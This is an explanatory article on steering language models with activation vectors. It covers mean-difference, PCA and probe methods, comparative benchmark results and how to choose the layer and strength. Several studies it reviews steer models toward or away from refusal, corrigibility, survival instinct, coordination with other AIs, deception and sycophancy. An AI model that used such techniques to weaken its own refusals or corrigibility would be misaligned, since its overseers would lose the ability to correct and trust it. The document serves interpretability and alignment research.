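# Choosing how to steer a language model: mean-difference, PCA and probe vectors, and conditional steering

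## What a steering vector is and three ways to compute one

A steering vector is a list of numbers that a developer adds to a language model's internal state while the model generates text, to change that text. The model's weights, the billions of numbers set in training, stay the same. Developers have used steering vectors to make chatbots refuse more or fewer requests, change the mood or topic of a text, and make answers more truthful. The main alternatives are prompting, which changes only the input, and fine-tuning, which trains the weights further. Steering takes little computing power. *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2023) reports that computing a vector took under five minutes on one graphics processor, while fine-tuning a 7-billion-parameter model on 1,000 examples took ten minutes on two.

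Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*, trace the idea of steering vectors to image generators, where researchers had shifted a model's internal state along a direction that corresponds to smiles. The first steering vectors for language models came from a numerical search that had to be repeated for each vector. The methods below instead record the model's internal state on example texts and compute the vector from the recordings by taking an average, finding the direction of greatest variation, or training a small classifier.

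### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a vector of fixed length (1,600 numbers in GPT-2-XL, an early OpenAI model) and passes these vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention part, which carries information from earlier tokens to later ones, and a feed-forward part, which works on each token separately. Neither part overwrites the vector it receives. Each computes something and adds the result:

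h (after layer l) = h (before layer l) + what layer l computes

This running sum is the residual stream. Its value h for one token at one layer is that token's activation, or hidden state. After the last layer, the model converts the final token's activation into probabilities for the next token, picks a token, adds it to the text, and repeats the process.

Steering puts one more term into the sum:

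h → h + αv

Here v is the steering vector and the coefficient α sets its strength. A positive α pushes the model towards the behaviour, and a negative one pushes it away. Every later layer reads the same running sum, so a vector added at layer 13 affects all the layers above it and, through attention, later tokens too.

Adding a fixed vector in this way isn't guaranteed to have a sensible effect. The method relies on the linear representation hypothesis. Xu, Mei and colleagues (2025), who developed the steering toolkit EasySteer, describe this as the idea that models encode concepts as linear structures in their hidden states. The hypothesis seems to hold for many concepts, but not all.

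### From contrastive pairs to a vector

The usual procedure starts with contrastive pairs, each made of two texts that differ mainly in whether they show the target behaviour. The developer runs the model on every text, records the activations at a chosen layer, and computes v from them. The developer then adds αv to the activations at that layer as the model generates text.

One pair from Panickssery and colleagues concerns corrigibility, here a model's willingness to let people change it. The question is whether the model consents to using more slang and less formal language, as its developers would like. Option A is yes and option B is no. The positive text is the question followed by "(A)", and the negative text ends in "(B)" instead. The texts are otherwise identical, so subtracting one activation from the other removes the topic, the wording and the format.

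Subtracting the activations does not remove the effect of the answer letter. Panickssery and colleagues found that they could separate the activations by whether the token was an A or a B at any layer, while separation by behaviour appeared only about a third of the way through the model's layers. If the corrigible answer were always A, the vector would partly represent "A rather than B". The developer has to vary which letter goes with the behaviour so that this part averages out.

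### Which tokens to read

Each activation belongs to one token, so the developer also has to choose which token's activation to record. In the models discussed here, a token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, so only the last token's activation can reflect the whole text. *Scaling laws for activation steering with Llama 2 models and refusal mechanisms* (2025) gives this reason for recording at the last token. Panickssery and colleagues record at the answer letter.

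Recording activations over the whole answer suits behaviours that unfold as the model writes. Zou, Phan and colleagues (2023) do this for honesty in *Representation Engineering*. They prompt the model to pretend to be either an honest or a dishonest person, follow both prompts with the same statement, and record at every token of the statement. Because the differing words come before the statement, the activations at each of its tokens can reflect the difference. One pair then gives many recordings, and the quirks of any single word matter less.

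Averaging over the whole prompt can give a vector with the same direction as the last-token vector. In the slang pair, every token before the answer letter is the same in both texts, so the activation differences there are zero. If the letter is the last of T tokens, the average is the last-token vector divided by T. When the positive and negative texts are unrelated, averaging is riskier because it also picks up any topic or format the positive prompts share.

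The token position also affects how much a misleading context reduces a direction's accuracy. Zou and colleagues used a truthfulness direction to pick answers after the user had stated a randomly chosen opinion. On TruthfulQA, a benchmark of common misconceptions, accuracy with the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model fell from 53.9% to 37.9% when they read the last token, but only from 52.4% to 51.8% when they read a token inside the word "truthfulness" in their prompt. But with the 70-billion-parameter model on ARC, a set of science questions, one of the tokens in "truthfulness" lost more accuracy than the last token (20.6 points against 17.4). These tests measure detection, meaning using a direction to tell whether a property is present, so they do not show which position gives the better vector for steering.

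### The extraction formulas

The simplest method needs a single pair. Turner and colleagues call it Activation Addition, or ActAdd, and their best-known vector comes from two one-word prompts:

v = h("Love") − h("Hate")

If one prompt has more tokens than the other, they pad the shorter one, then subtract position by position and add the result to the user's prompt at a chosen position. Given the opening "I hate you because", the unsteered model continued with an insult and the steered one with a declaration of love. The weakness is that a single pair contains every difference between its two texts, wanted or not. Panickssery and colleagues describe ActAdd as inconsistent across behaviours and fragile across prompts, and they average over hundreds of pairs instead:

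v = (1/N) Σ (hᵢ⁺ − hᵢ⁻)

where hᵢ⁺ and hᵢ⁻ are the activations for the positive and negative text of pair i. This is the mean difference. They named the method Contrastive Activation Addition (CAA), and later papers often cite it under the name Rimsky; DiffMean and mass-mean are the same calculation. An average of differences equals a difference of averages, so the formula also works on two unpaired sets of texts. Im and Li (2025), in *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods*, prove that among all fixed vectors this one minimises the average squared distance between h⁻ + v and h⁺. The result is about where the activations land. It doesn't settle whether the text changes as intended.

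Zou and colleagues use principal component analysis (PCA), a standard technique that finds the direction along which a set of points varies most. Their method, Linear Artificial Tomography (LAT), applies it to differences:

v = first principal component of the vectors ±(hᵢ⁺ − hᵢ⁻)

They scale each difference to length 1 before the PCA and, for behaviours such as honesty, flip the sign of every other difference. Between 5 and 128 pairs are typically enough. The method can run without labels, on texts paired at random. Labels are needed only at the end, to choose the vector's sign, because v and −v fit the differences equally well. EasySteer chooses the sign that puts positive examples further along v, on average, than negative ones.

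A variant skips the pairing and applies PCA to all the activations together:

v = first principal component of all hᵢ⁺ and hᵢ⁻ pooled

The third approach trains a probe, a linear classifier that takes an activation and estimates the probability that it came from a positive example:

p(positive) = sigmoid(w·h + b), and v = w

The sigmoid function maps any number into the range from 0 to 1, and training chooses the weights w and the offset b. In *Inference-Time Intervention*, Li, Patel and colleagues (2023) used probes to make a model's answers more truthful. They worked with individual attention heads rather than the whole residual stream. The attention part of a layer consists of several heads, each of which adds its own contribution to the stream. They trained one probe per head on question-and-answer texts, read at the last token. Many heads did no better than chance, while the best reached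 83.3% accuracy. They then shifted the output of only the most accurate heads, by α times the standard deviation of the activations along the chosen direction. Moving an activation along w is the quickest way to raise the probe's estimate that the answer is true. Li and colleagues also tried the mean difference as the direction for the same heads, so the method's name alone doesn't identify which vector is in use.

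The formulas also return vectors of different lengths. The length of the mean-difference vector is the distance between the average positive and average negative activations. PCA returns a vector of length 1, and the length of a probe's weight vector depends on how the probe was trained. A coefficient of 1 therefore changes the activations by a different amount for each method.

### A worked example in two dimensions

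Real activations have thousands of coordinates, but two are enough to show how the formulas can give different vectors. Suppose the negative examples lie at (0, −3), (0, −1), (0, 1) and (0, 3), and each positive example is its negative partner plus (2, 0). The behaviour changes the first coordinate, while the second varies for some unrelated reason, such as the topic of the text. In a second data set, the differences between partners alternate between (2, 3) and (2, −3), so the average difference is still (2, 0) but individual differences vary around it.

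| Method | Every difference is (2, 0) | Differences alternate between (2, 3) and (2, −3) |
|---|---|---|
| Mean difference | (2, 0) | (2, 0) |
| PCA of pooled activations | (0, 1) | (0, 1) |
| PCA of differences, centred | undefined | (0, 1) |
| PCA of activations minus each pair's midpoint | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |
| PCA of differences with random signs, many pairs | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |

In the first data set, pooled PCA returns the topic direction instead of the behaviour direction. PCA picks the direction of greatest variance without using the labels that mark which points are positive, and the eight points have a variance of 5 vertically (topic) and 1 horizontally (behaviour).

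The next three rows show the effect of centring. Standard PCA first subtracts the mean of its inputs. If every input is (2, 0), the mean is also (2, 0), and subtracting it leaves four zero vectors, so PCA has no direction to find. EasySteer's "Center PCA" instead subtracts each pair's midpoint, which leaves the points (1, 0) and (−1, 0), and these vary only horizontally. Randomly flipping the signs of the inputs also works, because it turns them into a mixture of (2, 0) and (−2, 0) with a mean close to zero, and subtracting that mean keeps the horizontal variation.

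Im and Li use the undefined case as an argument against PCA of differences. But their formula takes every difference as positive minus negative, and the method of Zou and colleagues avoids this failure by alternating the signs. A poor score for "PCA" is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which version produced it.

Every version of PCA gets the second data set wrong. Without centring, PCA compares the average squared size of the differences along each direction, which is 2² = 4 horizontally and 3² = 9 vertically, so it returns the vertical. Randomly flipping the signs of the differences doesn't help, because their squares stay the same. If the pairs had alternated between (2, 1) and (2, −1), the averages would have been 4 and 1, and PCA would have returned (1, 0). So PCA of differences, done carefully, agrees with the mean difference when the shift that all pairs share is larger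 than the scatter between pairs. This probably explains why some studies find the two vectors nearly identical while others find them far apart. In Im and Li's plot of real activations for corrigibility, for example, positive and negative examples differed along a direction almost at right angles to the PCA vector.

### Why the best detector can be the wrong vector to add

A probe has trouble when the unrelated variation in one coordinate is correlated with that in another. Large unrelated variance alone is not a problem, so a probe would find (1, 0) in the first data set above.

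Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013), in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, explain the point with brain recordings. One sensor measures a brain signal s plus a heartbeat d, and another measures only d. The best way to read s is to subtract the second sensor from the first, with weights (1, −1). The second sensor gets as much weight as the first although it contains none of the signal. Haufe and colleagues call these weights a filter, and they call the trace that the signal leaves across the sensors a pattern, which here is (1, 0). Adding the pattern to the recording makes it look as if s were present, whereas adding the filter would also change the second sensor, as though the heartbeat had changed.

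Steering adds something to the activations, so the same distinction applies. Take a mean difference of (2, 0), and suppose that within each class both coordinates have variance 1 and covariance 0.8. For bell-shaped classes with equal covariance the optimal linear classifier has weights

w = Σ⁻¹(μ⁺ − μ⁻)

where Σ is the covariance matrix within a class and μ⁺ and μ⁻ are the class means. This works out to a multiple of (1, −0.8), about 39 degrees away from the mean difference. The negative weight cancels noise: when the first coordinate is high by accident the second tends to be high too, and subtracting most of it corrects the reading.

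The correction is worth making for detection, which is usually measured by AUROC, the chance that a detector scores a random positive example above a random negative one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. *SWORDBENCH* (Zaigrajew, Baniecki and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for steering image models, computes AUROC by projecting every example onto the vector and counting the correctly ordered pairs. In the example, changing the scoring direction from (1, 0) to (1, −0.8) raises the AUROC from 0.92 to 0.99.

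The same correction does damage when the vector is used for steering. Adding the mean difference moves the average negative example by (2, 0), exactly to the centre of the positive class. Adding enough of the probe direction to move the first coordinate by 2 moves the example by (2, −1.6). Only about 3% of positive examples lie that far from the centre of their class, when distance is measured relative to the spread of the class. The probe would classify the steered activation as positive with great confidence, but the later layers would be processing a kind of activation they rarely receive.

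Multiplying a filter by the covariance matrix of the data converts it to the pattern. In this example, with classes of equal size, the overall variances are 2 and 1 and the covariance is still 0.8, so the filter (1, −0.8) becomes (2 − 0.64, 0.8 − 0.8) = (1.36, 0), which points along the mean difference.

Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2022), in *Navigating Neural Space*, compared the pattern with classifier weights in image classifiers, where researchers call such directions concept activation vectors. They estimated the pattern as the covariance between activations and labels divided by the variance of the labels. For yes-or-no labels, this is the mean difference up to scale. They then added known concepts to images, such as a timestamp on photographs of skin lesions, and compared each vector with the shift in activations between the same image with and without the concept. In VGG16, an image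 network, the pattern was closer to that shift at every layer on all three data sets, but the classifier weights separated the two classes better. The comparison somewhat favours the mean difference, because the shift is itself a difference between activations with and without the concept. It is still a reasonable test for steering, because a steering vector has to imitate that kind of shift.

How far a probe's direction is from the mean difference depends partly on its training. Im and Li show that when the weights start near zero, the first training step is almost in the direction of the mean difference, and later steps can move the probe away from it. So a briefly trained probe may steer better than a fully trained one, even though it classifies less accurately.

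Detection directions can still steer. In *Aggregate and conquer*, Beaglehole, Boix-Adserà and colleagues (2025) trained classifiers on the activations of Llama and Gemma models and extracted a steering vector for each layer from them. The vectors could switch a model's output from English to Mandarin while keeping the meaning of the sentence. Telling the two languages apart is trivial, and the researchers see no prior reason why a direction that does so should also translate. They regard the link between detection and steering as an open problem.

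## Which way of computing the direction works best

The first studies to compare directions favoured the mean difference for steering. Li and colleagues steered the same attention heads with the mean difference and with the probe weights, and the mean difference was clearly better at making answers truthful. Marks and Tegmark made the same comparison on true and false statements in *The Geometry of Truth* (2023). Adding their mean-difference direction changed the model's true-or-false judgements more than adding the probe's did, although the probe was the better classifier on the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2. Bajwa and Poesio (2026), in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, review both results and call the pattern a read/write dissociation, meaning that the direction that best detects a property in the activations isn't the best one for steering the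 model towards it. Both early studies were about truth, so they don't show whether the pattern holds for other behaviours.

### Why the mean difference lands closest

Im and Li's theorem gives a reason to expect the mean difference to win, and the proof takes two lines. Write D = h⁺ − h⁻ for the difference within one pair and μ for the average of D over all pairs. Then for any fixed vector v,

E‖h⁺ − (h⁻ + v)‖² = E‖D − v‖² = E‖D − μ‖² + ‖μ − v‖²

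The cross term vanishes because D − μ averages to zero. The first term on the right doesn't depend on v, and the second is zero only when v = μ.

Distance is an imperfect measure of behaviour because it counts errors in every direction equally, while the later layers may respond strongly to some directions and hardly at all to others. A vector that leaves the activation further from the positive examples overall could still steer better if it brings the activation closer in the directions that affect the next token. The theorem also covers only adding v to activations from negative examples, so it doesn't guarantee anything about adding v to an activation that already shows the behaviour.

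### The test on Llama 2

Im and Li tested the methods by steering the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model at layer 13 and giving it multiple-choice questions on seven behaviours. They measured the average probability the model gave to the answer showing the behaviour. For each method, they tried six multipliers from 0.5 to 3, kept the one that did best on separate validation questions, and then did the same with negative multipliers. The table covers four of the behaviours, and each cell gives the probability when steering towards the behaviour, then away from it.

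| Behaviour | Mean difference | Probe | PCA of differences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 87.5% / 23.3% | 79.2% / 48.7% | 64.5% / 63.0% |
| Corrigibility | 85.7% / 24.3% | 79.5% / 37.1% | 64.3% / 51.5% |
| Survival instinct | 61.7% / 22.1% | 43.1% / 34.5% | 54.5% / 33.7% |
| Coordination with other AIs | 68.9% / 13.9% | 41.7% / 21.3% | 46.7% / 24.3% |

The mean difference worked best in both steering directions on all seven behaviours, but the vectors also differed in length. The PCA vectors had length 1, so with multipliers capped at 3 they could never shift an activation by more than 3. The mean difference kept its natural length. Im and Li scaled the probe to one standard deviation of the activations along its direction. In their plot for corrigibility, the probe points in much the same direction as the mean difference but is far shorter, and they attribute its weaker result there to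 its short length.

On refusal, the PCA vector had almost no effect with either sign, which could mean that its direction was wrong or that it was too short. On survival instinct, switching the PCA vector's sign changed the probability by 21 points, so a length of 3 was not always too short. On corrigibility, the plot described earlier is separate evidence of a wrong direction, because the examples differ almost at right angles to the PCA vector. I expect the mean difference would keep some of its lead over PCA at equal lengths, but we can't tell how much from this experiment.

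The ranking partly changed for open-ended answers. GPT-4 rated each answer for the behaviour, and Im and Li calculated the rating with the vector added minus the rating with it subtracted, both at a multiplier of 1. The probe scored highest on corrigibility (7.6 points, against 2.3 for the mean difference), wealth seeking (2.5 against 0.4) and survival instinct (1.5 against 0.9). The mean difference scored highest on the other four behaviours.

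Only the corrigibility win is easy to interpret. Under the rating instructions for the other two, answers score high for accepting shutdown and for showing no interest in wealth, which is the opposite of the named traits. If the vectors point towards the named trait, a positive score means that steering had the opposite of its intended effect. The refusal ratings are also odd, because answers averaged 10 out of 10 whether the developer added or subtracted the probe vector. They averaged 10 and 9.6 with the mean difference, and stayed near 4.5 with the PCA vectors. The rating instructions did not cover fluency, so GPT-4 may have scored broken text as refusal.

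Im and Li also looked separately at questions where the unsteered model already preferred the target answer. The mean difference lowered that answer's probability for all seven behaviours, including by 44 points for corrigibility and 53 for survival instinct, while the probe raised it for all seven, by 1 to 12 points. They attribute this to the methods learning a vector that turns negative examples into positive ones, with an objective that ignores the vector's effect on examples that are already positive.

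The size of that harm is hard to reconcile with the main results. PCA of pooled activations barely changed corrigibility with either sign, and accuracy stayed at 62%, which suggests that the unsteered model already preferred the corrigible answer on about 62% of the questions. If the probability of those answers had fallen by 44 points on average, the overall probability could not have been above about 72%, but the main result is 85.7%. The two tests probably used different multipliers. The harm is still plausible, and it is one reason to steer only when the behaviour is missing.

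### AxBench: equal detectors, unequal steering

*AXBENCH* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) is a much larger comparison, covering 500 concepts and two sizes of Google's Gemma 2 model. Most of the concepts are topics or kinds of text, such as the Golden Gate Bridge or error messages in code, rather than behaviours like honesty. Each concept had 144 training examples, half of them positive.

In the detection test, each method had to distinguish texts containing the concept from texts that didn't, including decoys that used a related word in another sense. In the steering test, the model answered ordinary instructions with the vector added, and a language model gave each answer separate scores of 0, 1 or 2 for presence of the concept, relevance to the instruction, and fluency. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three, so it is zero if any of them is zero.

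| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Mean difference | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| PCA of differences | 0.712 | 0.127 |
| PCA of positive examples | 0.652 | 0.105 |
| Sparse autoencoder feature | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Autoencoder feature chosen by detection | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |

The mean difference and the probe tie at detection, but the mean difference scores more than twice as high at steering. The two autoencoder rows also show that better detection does not always bring better steering. A sparse autoencoder is a network that learns, without labels, to break activations into many features, each with its own direction. When Wu and colleagues picked the feature that best detected the concept instead of relying on the feature's existing label, detection rose from 0.695 to 0.917 but steering fell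 slightly.

These scores are low. An answer that scores above zero on all three criteria gets at least 1 overall, so an average of 0.239 means at least three quarters of the answers steered with the mean difference scored zero on at least one criterion. Prompting did far better, which is unsurprising when the task is to work a named topic into an answer.

Neither PCA result is a fair test of PCA on matched pairs. The row for positive examples comes from a method that uses only the variation among those examples, not how they differ from the negatives. The PCA of differences pairs activations at random, so many pairs contain two activations from the same class.

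Wu and colleagues controlled for vector length better than Im and Li did. They scaled the mean-difference, probe and PCA vectors to length 1, tried 14 strengths, chose the best one for each concept on five of ten instructions, and scored on the other five. But they set the strengths in proportion to the largest activation along each direction, so a direction along which activations vary little gets smaller steps. A probe that cancels noise can easily produce such a direction, which could still explain part of why the probe scored lower.

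Another problem is that GPT-4o-mini wrote the positive training examples, while the Gemma model under test wrote the negatives, so every direction may partly encode which model wrote the text. A classifier that only counted words reached an AUROC of 0.914, so good detection on this benchmark doesn't require a good representation of the concept.

ReFT-r1, which Wu and colleagues introduced, is the only vector method that comes anywhere near prompting. It trains one vector both to detect texts that contain the concept and to make the positive answers more probable when the vector is added to the model. The second goal directly optimises the effect on the output, which none of the three basic methods does. However, a vector trained only for the second goal scored 0.026, the worst of all.

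### Comparing directions at a matched step

Bajwa and Poesio set the length differently, scaling each direction so that a coefficient of 1 covers the gap between the average negative and average positive activations. They used the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 and studied three behaviours: deception, awareness that a situation is high-stakes, and sycophancy, meaning agreement with a user's false belief.

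For the mean difference, the step that matches the gap between the two averages is the full vector. Any other direction misses the positive average, so its step can match the gap only as measured along that direction, which makes the step shorter. In the earlier two-dimensional example, where the mean difference was (2, 0), the probe's step would be about (1.2, −1.0), with length 1.6 instead of 2. The gap is a sensible common unit for comparing directions, even though the steps differ in length.

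Their main measure of steering is a readout, in which the model reads a transcript without the behaviour while the vector is added to the transcript's tokens, then answers whether the behaviour was present. A score of 0 means the answer did not change, and a score of 1 means it changed as much as it would have for a transcript that shows the behaviour. The table gives results for a steering coefficient of 2 on test sets that differ from the training data. The "attention probe" learns which tokens to weight, while the other two methods average over all of them.

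| Behaviour | Detection: mean difference / probe / attention probe | Steering: mean difference / probe / attention probe |
|---|---|---|
| Deception (role-play) | 0.654 / 0.706 / 0.657 | 0.35 / 0.04 / 0.21 |
| High stakes | 0.737 / 0.774 / 0.755 | 1.34 / 0.32 / 0.68 |
| Sycophancy (arithmetic) | 0.802 / 0.825 / 0.861 | 0.40 / near 0 / 0.77 |

For deception and high stakes, the ordinary probe detected best and the mean difference steered best, which fits the read/write pattern. The pattern reversed for sycophancy, where the best detector was a mean difference read at the last token only (0.879) and the attention probe gave the best steering vector.

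Bajwa and Poesio attribute the reversal partly to the data. The sycophantic and honest replies follow the same template and usually differ only in the last word, so averaging over the reply dilutes the difference, whereas the attention probe could learn to give the answer more weight. The table supports this explanation, since of the two methods that average over tokens, the probe still detects better and the mean difference steers better. They never steered with the last-token mean difference, the obvious candidate. The choice of tokens may have mattered more here than the choice of formula.

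Dilution can't be the whole explanation, because averaging over a shared opening shortens the mean difference without changing its direction, as with the slang pair earlier. But 29% of the honest examples were replies to users who were right, and these have no sycophantic counterpart with the same opening, so their differences don't cancel as fully.

The readout often failed to predict what the model wrote. Bajwa and Poesio had Claude Haiku 4.5 rate generated replies from 1 to 10. On high-stakes prompts like those in training, the mean difference raised the rating from 4.1 to 7.5, while both probes raised it to about 5.3. On real conversations, the mean difference had a readout score of 1.34 but raised the rating only from 1.7 to 2.4.

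For sycophancy, the readout and the ratings of generated replies gave opposite results. At a coefficient of 1, the mean difference pushed the readout to −0.92, away from sycophancy, but raised the replies' sycophancy rating from 1.0 to 9.4. Coherence fell from 8.2 to 4.2, and at a coefficient of 2 the text collapsed. The attention probe, which did best on the readout, left the replies almost unchanged. The reversal therefore applies to how the model judges a transcript. In generated text, only the mean difference produced sycophancy, and it did so at only one strength, with a large loss of quality.

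### Can very different vectors do the same thing?

These comparisons assume that there is a right direction. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, argue that behaviour alone can't identify it. For small steps, adding αv to the activation changes the model's output by roughly αJv, where J is the matrix of sensitivities of the output to each coordinate of the activation. If some vector v₀ has Jv₀ = 0, then v and v + v₀ have the same effect. For example, if the activation has three numbers and the output depends only on the first two, adding any amount to the third number of v doesn't change the output.

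The tests used Llama 3.1 8B and a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, with traits such as formality and politeness. One pair of vectors had a cosine of −0.54, so they pointed in partly opposite directions, yet their effects were statistically equivalent. If the two vectors had equal length, the part they share, which is their average, holds only 23% of each one's squared length. Under the linear approximation, their effects could match only if the remaining 77% had no effect.

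That is possible, but the evidence for it is weaker than it sounds. The test compares one steered text with another, so two vectors that both do little would also pass. Venkatesh and Kurapath state that their vectors reliably shift behaviour, and steering did change the model's logits, the raw scores behind its next-token probabilities. But when they added to v a vector of the same length at right angles to it, the logits moved by between 54% and 105% as much as they had from the original steering. This casts doubt on the equivalence, even if the trait scores hardly changed.

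They point out that this shift was smaller than the one from replacing v with a random vector, with ratios of 0.67 to 0.73 for Qwen. Simple geometry predicts a ratio of about 0.71, because adding a perpendicular vector moves the activation by one vector length, while swapping v for a random vector, which in thousands of dimensions is almost perpendicular to it, moves it by about 1.41. The Llama ratios were lower, from 0.47 to 0.68, so there may be a real effect in that model.

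A low cosine similarity between two vectors doesn't prove that one of them is wrong, and a vector that steers the model successfully isn't necessarily the model's own representation of the trait.

### Choosing a direction in practice

The best default is the mean difference of matched pairs, computed at the tokens where the behaviour shows. It needs no training, and its length is a natural starting point. A probe is worth trying as a second candidate, at several strengths, especially if the mean difference damages inputs that already show the behaviour. When the classes separate well, the two directions can be nearly identical, with cosines up to 0.99, and the choice then hardly matters. PCA makes most sense when there are no labels. If a prompt could work, it is worth trying first, based on the AxBench scores, and a developer who is able to train should consider a method like ReFT-r1.

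Detection accuracy is a poor way to choose between candidate directions. A better test is to generate text at several strengths, on inputs with and without the behaviour, and rate the behaviour and the fluency. A direction is suspect if adding and subtracting it have the same effect, as with PCA on refusal, or if the behaviour appears at one strength and vanishes at the next. It is also suspect if fluency drops before the behaviour changes, or if a random vector of the same length works as well. If a direction does nothing, the vector may just be too short, so it is worth trying a larger coefficient before discarding it.

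## Choosing the layers, the strength and how vectors are combined

A developer with a steering vector still has to decide which layers to add it to and how strongly. These choices depend on each other, because the same coefficient can have no effect at one layer and ruin the text at another.

### Why middle layers usually work best

In the early layers, the model has not yet formed a representation of the behaviour from the words, so a steering vector has little to act on. In the last layers, the next token is mostly determined, and few layers remain to turn the added vector into different text. Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, searched every layer of four chat models for the best place to add mean-difference vectors for seven behaviours, including refusal and sycophancy. The best layers were 11 to 16 in the three models with 32 layers, and 17 to 19 in Qwen2.5 7B, which has 28. Im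 and Li's layer 13 is within the 11 to 16 range. Baroudi, Labrak and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Speech-Language Models*, found layers 10 to 16 best in a model that takes speech as input.

*Read-Best Is Not Steer-Best* (Wang, Dang and colleagues, 2026) tested a shortcut for choosing the layer, which is to steer where a probe detects the property most accurately. The tests covered emotions such as joy and anger in three models that accept text, sound and images.

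| Model | Layers | Best layer for the probe | Best layer for steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 28 | 27 | 20 |
| Phi-4-Multimodal | 32 | 25 | 15 |
| MiniCPM-o | 36 | 10 | 19 |

At layer 18 of the Qwen model, the joy vector raised the joy rating of the generated text by 0.15 on a scale from 0 to 1. At layer 27 it raised the rating by only 0.02, no more than a random vector did. The effect at layer 18 was thus about 7 times as large. The 26-fold gap reported in the abstract compares layer 27 with four layers steered at once. Both ratios are imprecise because the effect at layer 27 is so close to zero.

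Layers are numbered from 0, so layer 27 is the last, and only the conversion to next-token probabilities follows it. Wang and colleagues also converted the activation at each layer directly into token probabilities. The word for the emotion typically entered the 50 most likely tokens at layer 23, a few layers after steering worked best. This fits the idea that steering has to happen before the layers that determine the next token.

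The evidence from MiniCPM is weaker because steering four of its layers towards joy had no clear effect, so its "best" steering layer may be partly noise. Probe accuracy did correlate with the steering effect across layers, with a correlation between 0.36 and 0.55. It could therefore help rule out layers, but the final choice shouldn't be based on it.

### Layer sweeps, and predicting the layer without one

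The reliable way to find the layer is a sweep, in which the developer steers at each layer in turn and measures the behaviour on validation questions. Raj starts with coefficients of +1 and −1 at every layer and finds the layer where the two results differ most. He then tries eight coefficients from −2 to 2 on nine layers, that one and its neighbours, and keeps the layer with the largest combined gain in the two directions. For a 32-layer model this takes up to 64 + 72 = 136 runs per behaviour. Sweeping combinations of layers takes far more runs, because there are 4,960 ways to choose three layers out of 32.

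Nguyen, Gutiérrez-del-Pozo and colleagues (2026), in *TOPOSTEER*, try to predict good layers from the contrastive pairs alone. At each layer, they rescale every coordinate of the activations to the same spread and compute the difference within each pair. They treat each difference as a point and score the layer by the total length of the minimum spanning tree, which is the shortest set of lines between points that connects them all. They then apply the vector at the layers with the highest scores.

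If the differences were the numbers 1, 2 and 4, the score would be 3. Adding 10 to all of them would leave it at 3. So the score doesn't depend on the average difference, which is the steering vector itself, and it rises as the differences vary more between pairs. That is odd, because a single average describes the pairs poorly when their differences vary a lot. Nguyen and colleagues prove that more variation between examples raises their score and lowers a standard measure of how well the two classes separate. The two measures can therefore rank layers in opposite orders, but the proof doesn't show which order is better for steering.

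TopoSteer was tested on yes-or-no questions about six personality traits, using five models of 3 to 32 billion parameters and steering one, two or three layers. The main comparison was with LayerNavigator, an earlier method that scores layers by class separation and by how consistently the pairs point the same way. TopoSteer gave the target answer a higher probability than LayerNavigator did in 7 of the 15 comparisons, a lower probability in 7 and the same probability in one.

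A variant that first scales every difference to length 1 did better, with 10 wins, a tie and 4 losses. Its largest gain was on the 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, where it scored 79.7% with three layers, against 66.2% for LayerNavigator. But this variant discards the lengths of the differences, which the theory was meant to use, so the theory doesn't explain the best results.

W2S-Multi, which uses test steering to learn which layers to steer for each prompt, still did better than TopoSteer's main version, averaging 81.3% against 78.9%. It took 15.9 minutes for all six traits, compared with 8.4 for TopoSteer. Saving seven or eight minutes is a weak reason to skip a sweep on models of this size.

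### Why a raw coefficient is hard to interpret

Activations have different lengths at different layers. In Qwen2.5 7B, Dang and Ngo (2026), in *Selective Steering*, found that the length grows quickly in the early layers, levels off in the middle and rises sharply near the output. Steering vectors differ in length too. A more useful number is the relative strength:

relative strength = |α| × (length of v) / (typical length of an unsteered activation)

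Suppose the coefficient α is 1.5, the vector has length 4 and activations at that layer typically have length 20. The relative strength is 1.5 × 4 / 20 = 0.3. If the developer uses the same vector and coefficient at a layer where activations typically have length 60, the relative strength falls to 0.1.

A coefficient chosen at an earlier layer can also be too large at a deeper one. Baroudi and colleagues needed smaller coefficients at deeper layers, which they attribute to fewer later layers rescaling the added vector. But their coefficient multiplies each layer's own mean difference, so the smaller coefficients may also reflect mean-difference vectors that get longer with depth.

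Some methods scale the steering vector to the size of the activations. Wang and colleagues scale the vector to length 1, then multiply it by 0.12 times the length of the current activation before adding it. *Steering Follows Geometry, Not Labels* (2026), on emotion in a speech model, uses the layer's median activation length instead. Its code also shrinks the addition steadily towards zero at the last layer, so the same coefficient still gives a smaller push relative to activation length in later layers.

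Relative strength measures how far a vector moves the model's activations, not how much it changes behaviour. When Raj replaced his vectors with random ones of the same length, the average change in behaviour fell from 12.4 percentage points to almost nothing.

### Raj's procedure: choose, freeze, then test

The coefficient with the largest effect on the behaviour usually also does damage. Raj's procedure limits the damage in advance and is a good model for other developers. He split the examples for each behaviour into three sets: one to compute the vectors, one to choose the settings and one for the final test. For sycophancy, these had 900, 300 and 300 examples.

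1. Choose the layer with the sweep described above, looking only at the behaviour.
2. At that layer, measure each coefficient's effect on the behaviour and on three ability tests: MMLU (academic knowledge), ARC-Challenge (science questions) and HellaSwag (choosing a plausible continuation).
3. Discard any coefficient that might cost more than the cap on any of the three tests, and keep the remaining one that changes the behaviour most. If nothing useful remains, leave the model unsteered.
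4. Freeze the layer and the coefficient, and test both the behaviour and the abilities on new questions. A failure here doesn't lead to another round of tuning.

The cap on accuracy loss applies to the pessimistic end of the 95% confidence interval. If accuracy fell by 1 point and the interval runs from a loss of 2.5 points to a gain of 0.5, the setting exceeds a 1-point cap but stays within a 3-point cap. To pass the final test, a setting has to stay within the cap and produce a behaviour change whose interval excludes zero.

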